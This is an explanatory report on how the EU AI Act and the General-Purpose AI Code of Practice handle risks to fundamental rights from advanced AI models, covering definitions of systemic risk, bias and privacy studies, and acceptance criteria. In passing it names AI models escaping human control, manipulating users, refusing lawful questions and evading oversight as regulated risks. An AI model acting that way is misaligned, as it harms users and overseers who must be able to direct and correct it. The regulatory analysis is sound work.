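# Risks to fundamental rights from general-purpose AI in the EU Code of Practice

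## What the AI Act and the Code say about fundamental rights

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models, such as large language models, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. Under EU law, a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 to help providers comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote the Code in three chapters. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few that make the most advanced models.

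The Code addresses risks to fundamental rights in its Safety and Security chapter. A provider that has signed the Code (a signatory) must consider these risks, but it must assess one in full only if it first concludes that the risk is "systemic", a term the AI Act defines narrowly. Four other risks need no such conclusion because every signatory has agreed in advance to treat them as systemic.

### The rights concerned

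Fundamental rights here are the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (European Union, 2016). The Charter has the same legal rank as the EU treaties. It binds the EU's institutions, and national authorities when they apply EU law. It affects private companies mostly through legislation, such as data protection law or the AI Act. The chapter's examples of risk correspond to four of the Charter's articles.

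Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees everyone "respect for his or her private and family life, home and communications". An image generator can turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a realistic nude. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amends the AI Act, describes such images as sexual violence. It bans AI systems intended to produce them, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

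Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data. Organisations must process it fairly, for specified purposes and on a lawful basis, and people have a right to see the data collected about them and to have it corrected. A language model can repeat a private address from its training data or invent a criminal conviction for a named person. Correcting an invented conviction is hard because the model generates it from billions of numerical parameters, so there is no file entry to change.

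Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground, including sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. In the recitals to the 2026 amendments, the Parliament and the Council gave the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can in effect exclude certain groups from public services. If such a tool runs on a general-purpose model that gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names, every other product built on that model may have the same fault.

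Article 11 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information and ideas without interference by public authority. Many people now ask chatbots about politics, and a model that refuses lawful questions, or regularly leaves out one side of a controversy, limits what they can find out. This is less clearly a legal breach than a discriminatory score is, because the interference comes from a company and not from the state. Safeguards can also interfere with freedom of expression. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union accepted that their own ban on sexualised fakes does so, and defended it as proportionate. A provider that filters a model's output to protect another right faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

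### Which models fall under the rules, and what providers owe

The AI Act's heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *Article 51*, the AI Act Service Desk's copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, sets out two ways a model can enter this class. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

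The Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act when making such a decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists among them the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation. The Commission also mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The number of users directly affects the risk to rights because a biased model harms more people when more people use it.

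The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. In a July 2025 statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years and asked the Commission to consider updating it. The Commission has the power to do so, but a year later the threshold was still 10^25.

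Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must do four things on top of what the Act requires of all providers:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
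- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The words "fundamental rights" do not appear in any of these duties. The duties cover those rights only through the term "systemic risk", so how far they do so depends largely on how Article 3(65) defines that term.

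### The definition of systemic risk

The definition is one long sentence with three elements, and a risk must satisfy all of them.

1. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". How strictly to read "specific" is the most difficult question for anyone assessing a risk to a right, and it needs separate treatment.
2. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from harm, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", to any of five things: fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety and society as a whole.
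3. It must be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the provider through the firms that build on its model to the people who use their products.

Fundamental rights appear in the second element, as one of the things through which a risk can have a significant impact. Harm to a right therefore does not by itself make a risk systemic. A model that leaks one person's medical history may well infringe Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, and data protection law will apply, but the leak is not a systemic risk unless the other elements are also present. The wording does not rank fundamental rights below public security or health.

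Recital 110 of the EU AI Act elaborates on the definition of systemic risk. Recitals explain what lawmakers meant and guide interpretation, but they create no duties. This one includes "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among its examples of systemic risk, and model fairness among the factors that influence such risks. It also lists dangers to which, according to the lawmakers, international approaches have so far drawn attention. These include weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and self-replicating models, but also "harmful bias and discrimination" that endangers individuals and whole societies, and the harming of privacy "with threats to democratic values and human rights". The recital is therefore evidence that bias and privacy harms can be systemic risks, but they must still meet the three elements of the definition in Article 3(65).

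### The list of risks in the chapter

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides a working list of risks in Appendix 1 of its Safety and Security chapter. Appendix 1.1 begins with five types, all taken from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

The Code's examples include risks to freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, and privacy and the protection of personal data. Other examples concern major accidents, critical infrastructure, public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security and democratic processes. The list also covers risks from concentration of power and from illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The drafters did not sort the examples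 by type, and they noted that the types overlap. Sexualised fakes, for instance, could count as a risk to fundamental rights or to society, and a signatory has to consider them either way.

Appendix 1.4 is shorter and has more force. It contains the four specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, where a model makes weapons easier to obtain or more destructive;
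- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The drafters based this selection on the five types, on the nature and sources of the risks, and on the international approaches in recital 110. But the recital's account of those approaches also includes bias and privacy, and neither became a specified risk. Appendix 1.4 gives no further reason for the choice.

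Of the four systemic risks specified in the Code, only harmful manipulation has a description that mentions fundamental rights. The Code states that capabilities for manipulation "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, including exploitation based on protected characteristics". Every signatory therefore gives some harm to rights a full assessment. A model that manipulates elderly users over many conversations to change how they vote would fall under this risk, at least if the campaign reached a large population. A biased tool for sorting job applications would not, because it does not distort anyone's beliefs in order to steer them, and neither would a model that discloses personal data.

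Loss of control is less closely linked to fundamental rights. Its description refers to misalignment with human values, and elsewhere in the appendix the drafters give disregard for fundamental rights as their example of such misalignment. But the specified risk is about people being unable to direct or stop a model, and a model can discriminate even if people can easily switch it off.

### Two routes to a full assessment

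The difference between the two lists takes effect in Measure 2.1 of the chapter, under which a signatory must identify the systemic risks of its model by two routes. Identifying the specified risks takes no judgement, because they count as identified by being listed in Appendix 1.4.

Every other risk, including every risk to fundamental rights outside the specified four, goes through a process with three steps.

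1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. It works from the five types and draws on the examples under them. It must take into account general research and data, what it knows about its own and similar models (including serious incidents and near misses), and relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and other bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for the purpose.
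2. It analyses the nature and the sources of each risk on the list. The potential sources in the appendix include "discriminatory bias" and capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights.
3. On the basis of that analysis, it decides which of the risks are systemic.

For the risk of cyber offence from a new language model, a signatory has to write scenarios for how the model might enable a major cyberattack, run evaluations, model and estimate the risk, monitor it after release and decide whether it is acceptable. For discrimination, the signatory first adds the risk to its list and studies it. It has to do the same work as for cyber offence only if it concludes that discrimination by this model is systemic. Otherwise, the chapter's process for that risk ends, and the model may go on sale without a full assessment of it.

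The signatory has limited discretion in judging whether a risk is systemic. Samwald and colleagues wrote in the chapter that, in cases of doubt, signatories should read Appendix 1 in good faith and in light of the probability and severity of harm and the statutory definition. Signatories have also undertaken to draw on the examples, so a company that left non-discrimination off its list without considering it would depart from Measure 2.1. Still, the company that wants to sell the model is the first to judge whether the risk is systemic.

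### What signing does

The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds providers whether or not they sign it. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body has adopted at the Commission's request. A provider that uses neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

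Signatories do not get a presumption of conformity, which would require the authorities to treat them as compliant unless the contrary is shown. Some commentators say they do, but under the EU AI Act the presumption comes from following harmonised standards. According to the chapter's opening page, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Parliament and the Council settled the matter in July 2026 by writing that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

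The same amendments removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure. Under the amended Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. In doing so, it takes utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission and the Board have found this Code adequate. Their finding concerns the text, and a signatory cannot use it as proof of its own compliance. If a signatory followed every step of Measure 2.1 but wrongly concluded that a risk to privacy was not systemic, the Commission could still find that it had breached Article 55.

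Signing the Code has practical advantages. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Other providers must report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

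### Who has signed

*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, 2025) reported the first signatures on 1 August 2025. The Commission's list of September 2026 has 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which commits it to Measure 2.1 like the others. Signing does not mean that a company has a model with systemic risk, and several of the smaller firms may never need the Safety and Security chapter.

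Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and it is not on the 2026 list of signatories. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent. If any of these companies places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must comply with Article 55 in full, but without the division between specified and other risks, which exists only in the Code. The provider has to work directly from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which lists fundamental rights alongside public health and public security.

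## Deciding whether a risk to a right is systemic

Once a signatory has listed risks to non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression as candidates, it has to study each one and decide whether it is systemic. Appendix 1.2 of the Safety and Security chapter describes the nature of systemic risks, and Appendix 1.3 lists their possible sources, but neither contains a threshold or a scoring method. The signatory has to apply the three elements of the statutory definition to its own model. Two of these elements, specificity to high-impact capabilities and impact on the Union market, have more than one plausible meaning.

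### The nature and sources of a risk

In Appendix 1.2, Samwald and colleagues separated essential characteristics from contributing ones. The three essential characteristics repeat the elements of the definition. The six contributing characteristics go further than the Act:

- capability-dependent: the risk grows with a model's capabilities or may appear only at the frontier;
- reach-dependent: it grows with the model's reach;
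- high velocity: it can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond;
- compounding or cascading: it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions;
- difficult or impossible to reverse;
- asymmetric: a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The contributing characteristics inform the judgement, but they have no fixed weight. A language model that ranks job applications might mark down people with foreign names. The harm grows with the number of employers who use the model, and it is hard to undo because rejected applicants seldom learn the reason and the job has gone to someone else. It is not asymmetric, though, because it comes from many ordinary decisions. The harm from an image model that undresses people in photographs is asymmetric, because one user can make thousands of images, and it is also hard to undo, because nobody can recall the images once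 they circulate.

Appendix 1.3 sorts sources of systemic risk into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and a third group of other features and circumstances, such as its access to tools. The first group includes capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights. Discriminatory bias and the tendency to make things up are propensities. The third group includes the number of business users and end users, counting people who use the model through another company's product, and how easily an attacker can remove the model's safeguards.

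The definition of systemic risk requires a risk to be specific to *capabilities*, so a provider could argue that bias never qualifies because it is a propensity learned from training data. That argument is weak, since the Code lists propensities and user numbers as potential sources of systemic risk. But the risk must still be connected to the capabilities of advanced models.

### Three readings of "specific"

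Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, set out three ways to understand that connection.

Under a *category* reading, a type of risk can be systemic only if it is unique to the most advanced models. Discrimination would not qualify, because older models discriminate too. But older models can also give some help with cyberattacks or bioterrorism, so this reading could exclude the risks that every signatory has agreed to treat as systemic.

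On a *level* reading, a systemic risk may be of a type that older models also pose, but its level must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the assessor compares that combination between advanced and less advanced models. For example, if an older model gives a would-be bioterrorist a little help and a new one gives far more, the risk is systemic.

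On a *shared-capability* reading, the risk need only stem from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text or generating images, even if less advanced models can do it too. Discrimination and invented facts would then qualify easily.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule, but they conclude that the level reading prevails. It fits the definition of risk in Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act and recital 110, under which systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Their objection to the shared-capability reading is that Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. They also rely on Appendix 1.3.1 of the Code, which they read as listing narrower capabilities such as cyber offence. That point is less persuasive, because the list also includes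 processing several kinds of media and using tools, which many ordinary models can do.

Their last support is paragraphs 34 and 35 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). These paragraphs explain how a provider can contest the classification of its whole model by showing, for instance with benchmark results, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities and therefore presents no systemic risks. This counts against the shared-capability reading, because no language model could pass such a test if writing text were a high-impact capability. But it does not help anyone choose between category and level, or decide which risks of an already classified model are systemic.

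Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that, on the level reading, a risk that is about the same in advanced and less advanced models is not systemic, however high it is in absolute terms. They cite cases of image models well behind the frontier that produced sexualised fakes. A new image generator that is no worse in this respect than its predecessors would create no systemic risk of this kind, even though non-consensual intimate images are among the Code's own examples. The point of comparison also changes over time. According to paragraph 38 of the guidelines, the level that counts as high-impact capabilities will change as models improve, so a model can drop out of the most advanced group while the harm it does stays the same.

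### A second hurdle

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-society organisation, objected to the specificity test while the Code was being drafted. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) describes the test as a second hurdle. After a model crosses the technical threshold for systemic risk, each risk to a right must also be shown to relate specifically to the model's high-impact capabilities. CDT argues that crossing the threshold should largely settle whether a risk is systemic, because a model above it will probably become the foundation for many products and will amplify existing risks through its scale. The final Code gives rights a firmer place on the list of examples than the third draft did, but specificity remains an essential characteristic, so the objection still applies.

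The wording of the Act supported the drafters' position. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks, and the definition of systemic risk includes the word "specific", which would be redundant if every risk of a large model qualified. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs called this the core component of the definition. They asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

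A practical argument also favors reading "systemic" narrowly. If a harm is equally common in models that Article 55 doesn't cover, imposing heavy duties on a few companies will leave most of it in place and draw evaluators away from dangers that only those companies' models pose. Hacker and colleagues report a related worry from the negotiations that a broad list of risks to rights would make providers' costs harder to predict.

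This is a good argument for some specificity test, and CDT does not really answer the textual point. It is a weaker argument for excluding all risks to rights. The drafters told signatories to draw on non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression when compiling their lists of risks, which would be odd if no risk to these rights could ever pass the test. It is still unclear how a provider should measure the level of a risk, and especially whether a larger number of victims raises it.

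### An example with invented numbers

Suppose employers use an older model to screen 1 million job applicants, and it wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 20,000 people, because of their ethnic origin. Suppose also that a newer, more capable model wrongly rejects only 1% for the same reason, but employers use it to screen 50 million applicants. It would then wrongly reject 500,000 people. The number of people harmed would be 25 times higher, even though the rate had halved.

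| Reading of "specific" | Comparison | Does the newer model's risk qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Both models discriminate | No |
| Level, per applicant | 2% against 1% | No |
| Level, over all applicants | 20,000 against 500,000 | Yes |
| Shared capability | The newer model screens text, as advanced models can | Yes |

The level reading gives two answers, depending on whether reach counts. Three passages support counting it. Recital 110 mentions reach alongside capabilities, and Appendix 1.3 lists user numbers among the sources of systemic risk. In the chapter's recitals, signatories also accept that they should extrapolate "current adoption rates" when they identify systemic risks, which would have little point if adoption were irrelevant.

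One argument against counting reach towards specificity is that it uses the same fact twice, since the definition's second element already mentions reach as one way for a risk to affect the Union market. Appendix 1.2 also separates reach-dependence from specificity and lists it only as a contributing characteristic.

One way to decide is to ask why the newer model has more users. If employers adopted it because it can read applications in every EU language and rank them without supervision, its wider reach comes from its capabilities, and the extra harm is fairly specific to them. If it spread because a software company bundled it with an office suite, the link between its capabilities and the extra harm is much weaker.

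The comparison also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If employers had put all 50 million applicants through the older model, it would have wrongly rejected 1 million, twice as many as the newer model. A provider could use that figure to argue that its model reduces discrimination, but the argument holds only if employers would have used the older model on that scale. If human recruiters would have read most of those applications, the provider needs to use the recruiters' error rate instead.

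### Impact on the Union market

The second element of the definition requires a significant impact on the Union market. Hacker and colleagues distinguish a narrow reading of this requirement, limited to economic and commercial interests, from a broad one. The narrow reading draws on the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the internal market. It also fits the Act's origins in product safety law.

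They prefer the broad sense. The definition refers to an impact on the market due to negative effects on fundamental rights, and Article 1 makes protecting those rights one of the Act's aims. They argue that the Union market is a legal construction that includes fundamental rights, so serious harm to those rights also harms the market. They concede that the wording is not conclusive, because the definition still requires some impact on the market besides the harm itself. They want the Commission to clarify the point in guidelines, or lawmakers to do so in a new recital. In the long run, they would delete the requirement of an impact on the market.

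The choice between the narrow and broad senses matters little for discrimination, which has economic effects even in the narrow sense. Hacker and colleagues note that biased hiring keeps workers out of the jobs that suit them best, and that biased credit scoring or insurance pricing restricts protected groups' access to capital. Privacy is an intermediate case, since firms may refuse to entrust customer records to a model that leaks them. A model that produces a slanted account of an election may have no measurable commercial effect, so the broad sense may be the only one that covers political content.

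### Discrimination

Whether bias grows with capability depends on the kind of bias. CDT relied on a 2024 study of dialect prejudice by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which tested how language models judge speakers of African American English when only the dialect indicates their race. CDT reported that larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises another of Hofmann's results, that the gap between open and hidden bias was especially wide in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models described African Americans favourably when a prompt mentioned race, but still attached negative judgements to the dialect.

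Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) later found something similar in German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, they gave ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, pairs of writers, one using standard German and the other using one of seven dialects. In one task the models assigned adjectives to the writers. In another they decided, for example, which writer to send to a recruiter for psychiatrists and which to a recruiter for farmworkers. All ten models showed bias against dialect speakers. The study tested a larger and a smaller version of four model families. In the decision task with dialect texts, the larger version was more biased in all 22 comparisons with a statistically significant difference. This is the most useful evidence for the level reading because it concerns decisions about people and the bias rises with model size, regardless of the number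 of users.

Broader tests give less consistent results. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) tested models with questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. Accuracy rose from 49% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 89% in the largest, but bias followed no simple trend with size. Compressing the models reduced the number of biased answers in 26 of 50 cases, but in 20 of those 26 the model also became more likely to answer "unknown" when the text contained the answer. A provider that reports a falling bias score should therefore check whether its model has become fairer or just declines to answer more often. The largest model in the study, at 12 billion parameters, was far smaller than frontier models.

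The way a test presents social groups can also change its result. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) measured the correlation between bias and parameter count on five benchmarks, for gender, race and religion. Bias rose significantly with model size in 9 of 15 cases when the test asked models to compare groups, but in only 1 of 15 when it presented each group in isolation.

*Edu-MMBias* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. It found that bias fell steadily with size in the LLaVA family, but in Qwen3-VL it peaked at 8 billion parameters and was lower at 32 billion. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5, which is much nearer the frontier, by having it write stories about people in pictures. GPT-5 still showed clear bias, scoring 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race, but these scores were well below the open models'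 average of 29.3.

A provider could use these results to argue that discrimination is a general fault of language models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) would support that argument, since all ten models in the study, from several parts of the world, linked African American English with negative adjectives when judging a potential roommate. Hacker and colleagues also call the evidence on model size mixed, but they conclude that large-scale discrimination is systemic, largely because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. That conclusion depends on counting a model's reach. If reach were excluded, a provider would still have some grounds for identifying hidden bias as systemic, but would struggle to show that discrimination in general is worse in its most advanced model.

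### Privacy

The link with size is more direct for memorised personal data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues gave models the opening of passages from their training data and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word. Larger models did so more often than smaller ones from the same family. Models were also more likely to reproduce passages that appeared many times in the training data, so a developer can reduce the problem by removing duplicates. The main models had at most 6 billion parameters and the passages were not limited to personal data, so the experiment does not show how often a current chatbot discloses someone's address. But it gives providers reason to expect the risk to grow with model size unless they take countermeasures.

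A provider cannot leave a risk off its list of systemic risks on the grounds that it already uses safeguards such as deduplication and output filters. Those belong to mitigation, which comes later. The Commission rejected a similar argument in paragraph 40 of its guidelines, reasoning that safeguards do not exempt a model from classification because the risk is still there and the provider must keep assessing it. The paragraph concerns whole models, but the reasoning also applies well to single risks.

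Models appear to invent personal data less often as they advance, which is the opposite of the trend for leaked data. Hacker and colleagues cite figures from Chelli and colleagues, who found invented content in 40% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, and other research in which the rate falls with model size and with each generation. An advanced model may still do more damage with each error because it writes more convincingly and adds plausible sources. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children, and Hacker and colleagues regard such a case as serious for the individual but not systemic if it remains exceptional. They see at best a "narrow road" to treating invented facts as systemic. A provider should therefore assess leaked and invented personal data separately, since a single verdict on "privacy" would hide the difference between them.

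### Freedom of expression

Evidence on slanted or suppressed political content is thinner. *PowerBench* (2026) comes closest. It tests how often models refuse requests that would shift power. It compared 24 models' refusals of geopolitical requests for the American and the Chinese side, and 22 models' refusals across eight languages. Neither the difference between sides nor the difference between languages rose or fell detectably with a model's capability. Only bias against requesters that were AI agents grew, and that has no bearing on anyone's freedom of expression. With so few models, the tests could have missed a modest trend. Unequal refusals are also only one form of suppression, since a model can answer every question but regularly leave out one side.

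One reason to expect only a weak link between this risk and capability is that what a chatbot refuses to discuss depends heavily on its developer's policy, and a developer can train a small model to avoid a subject as easily as a large one. On the level reading, a provider therefore has little basis for calling this risk systemic unless reach counts. If reach counts, the case is much stronger, because a single decision about what the model may discuss affects everyone who uses it, including people who use it through other companies' products.

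A provider should not conclude from the shortage of studies that the risk is low. In the chapter's recitals, signatories accept the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The provider of a widely used model therefore has reason to test the model's answers to political questions in several languages before deciding that the risk is not systemic.

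## Measuring, accepting and reporting the risk

Once a signatory identifies a risk to a right as systemic, Measures 2.2 to 7.7 of the Safety and Security chapter govern the full assessment, the decision on release and the report to the AI Office. They set detailed rules on method but no limit on how much discrimination, leakage of personal data or suppression of lawful speech a provider may accept.

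### From scenario to estimate

Under Measure 2.2, the signatory writes scenarios in which the risk could materialise. For discrimination in hiring, a scenario might describe a recruitment firm building a biased model into software that hundreds of employers use. The signatory decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be.

The signatory then gathers information that does not depend on its own model. Besides literature reviews and incident databases, Samwald and colleagues suggest surveys and community consultations on how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. Surveys and consultations are especially useful for assessing risks to rights, because people from an affected group may recognise a stereotype that the testing team would miss. These methods are only examples, and the signatory can choose others.

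Next come the model evaluations, which must be at least state of the art. They can examine a model's propensities and effects as well as its capabilities, so tests for bias fit in easily. Appendix 3 requires three qualities of them:

- internal validity: the results are accurate for the test itself, which a provider can show with large enough samples, for example;
- external validity: the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test;
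- reproducibility: others can obtain consistent results with the same data and methods.

The test conditions must also match the expected use. For the recruitment scenario, evaluators should run the model in similar recruitment software, with similar instructions, instead of asking it general questions about ethnic groups. The team needs knowledge of the subject as well as technical skill. The Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

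Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless the signatory searches early and finds nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through a full assessment, provided the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model could therefore go without outside testing for bias if it is no more biased than such a reference model and does not differ from it in other relevant ways.

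Finally, the signatory maps out the steps that lead from the model to the harm and estimates the harm's probability and severity. Under Measure 3.4, the estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high", or a single word such as "moderate".

### What existing tests cover

A provider cannot rely on public benchmarks alone to measure these risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. They used a language model to sort the questions, after checking its labels against those of human experts on a sample of 597. None of the questions covered evading human oversight or two other capabilities central to loss of control.

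Discriminatory bias had 56,249 questions, more than any other category except the tendency to make things up. But 96.4% of them came from one benchmark, BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes in ambiguous situations. BBQ covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western perspective. Prandi and colleagues point out that it has gaps in its coverage of combined characteristics, such as race and gender together, and of bias in particular professional settings. A good BBQ score is therefore weak evidence that a model will rank Bulgarian job applications fairly.

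The count for invented content, over 100,000 questions, is even less informative about rights. Most of these questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, which the researchers counted because a wrong answer to a factual question can be an invention. They do not measure how often a model makes up a crime and attributes it to a named person.

The study's list of 13 capabilities omits the one in the final Code that concerns persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights, and none of its categories covers leaked personal data. The study also looks only at public benchmarks, so it cannot show what providers test in-house.

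### Tiers and other acceptance criteria

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory writes down in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The usual method is to define a set of risk tiers. For cyber offence, a low tier might cover models that can explain known attacks, and a high tier might cover models that can find and exploit new weaknesses without help. Signatories must define tiers in terms of capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

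Defining risk tiers by capabilities fits bias poorly because bias is a propensity. Two models may be equally good at reading and ranking CVs but differ greatly in how they treat minority names. A provider may add propensities to a tier, for instance by combining the ability to rank applications unsupervised with a certain gap between groups, but the capability then does little to distinguish more biased models from less biased ones.

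For risks outside the four specified ones, Measure 4.1 allows other appropriate acceptance criteria if risk tiers are unsuitable. A provider can therefore set a limit on a measured gap. For example, it could limit the difference in refusal rates between languages for political content. Tiers may suit leaked personal data better, since a provider can measure how much of its training data an attacker can extract.

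The signatory must justify its chosen criterion in its Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risks, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must also apply a safety margin that allows for errors in its tests, later changes in the model and safeguards that fail. The signatory also proposes the size of this margin.

### An example with CVs

Suppose a provider gives its model the same set of CVs twice, once with majority names and once with minority names. The model shortlists 45% of the first set and 40% of the second (all the figures in this example are invented). Dividing 40 by 45 gives a ratio of 0.89. The model passes if the provider requires a ratio of at least 0.80 and fails if it requires 0.90. The Code contains neither threshold. If a million people with minority names applied, the five-point gap would mean 50,000 fewer of them on shortlists.

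The verdict also depends on the sample size. For three sample sizes, the table shows the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the result. The provider could require the lower end of that range, not just the measured ratio, to reach 0.80. It could also add a safety margin of 0.05, in case the model behaves worse in real recruitment than in the test.

| CVs in each set | 95% interval for the ratio | Lower end at least 0.80? | Lower end at least 0.85? |
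|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.71 to 1.12 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 0.80 to 0.98 | Yes, barely | No |
| 10,000 | 0.86 to 0.92 | Yes | Yes |

With 200 CVs, the interval includes a ratio of 1, which would mean equal treatment. A provider could truthfully report no statistically significant difference, while a stricter provider would fail the same model on the same data because it could not rule out a ratio of 0.71. Under a criterion of 0.90, the measured ratio fails at every sample size. But a provider that failed a model only when the whole interval was below 0.90 would pass this one even with 10,000 CVs.

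It therefore matters whether uncertainty counts for or against release. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 implies that it should count against release, since signatories must allow for the limits of their assessments. The chapter's glossary mentions sample size and statistical significance as ways to show that a test is sound, but sets no minimum for either. The provider in this example could get narrower intervals from the same data by comparing each CV with its copy, instead of treating the two sets as unrelated, as the table does.

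The result also depends on the choice of measure. If the model shortlisted 10% of one set and 5% of the other, the gap would still be five points, but the ratio would drop to 0.50. A pass on any of these measures means only that the provider considers the systemic risk acceptable. An employer who uses the model could still break discrimination law.

### Can rights be scored?

Some legal scholars object to scoring harm to rights by probability and severity because they consider it a contradiction to measure the value of a fundamental right. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) try to answer this objection in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They accept that there is no obvious unit for measuring such harm. Money can measure damage to property but not harm to freedom of expression, and the Commission stated in its impact assessment for the Act that effects on fundamental rights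 could not be quantified, at least in monetary terms.

The estimated probability of harm also depends on how a provider calculates it. The chance that any one conversation with a chatbot causes harm may be tiny, while the chance that at least one conversation does so within a year is high. A provider that estimates probability only from past observations could collect little data, observe no harm and report a risk of zero. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of convenient choice "risk hacking". They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

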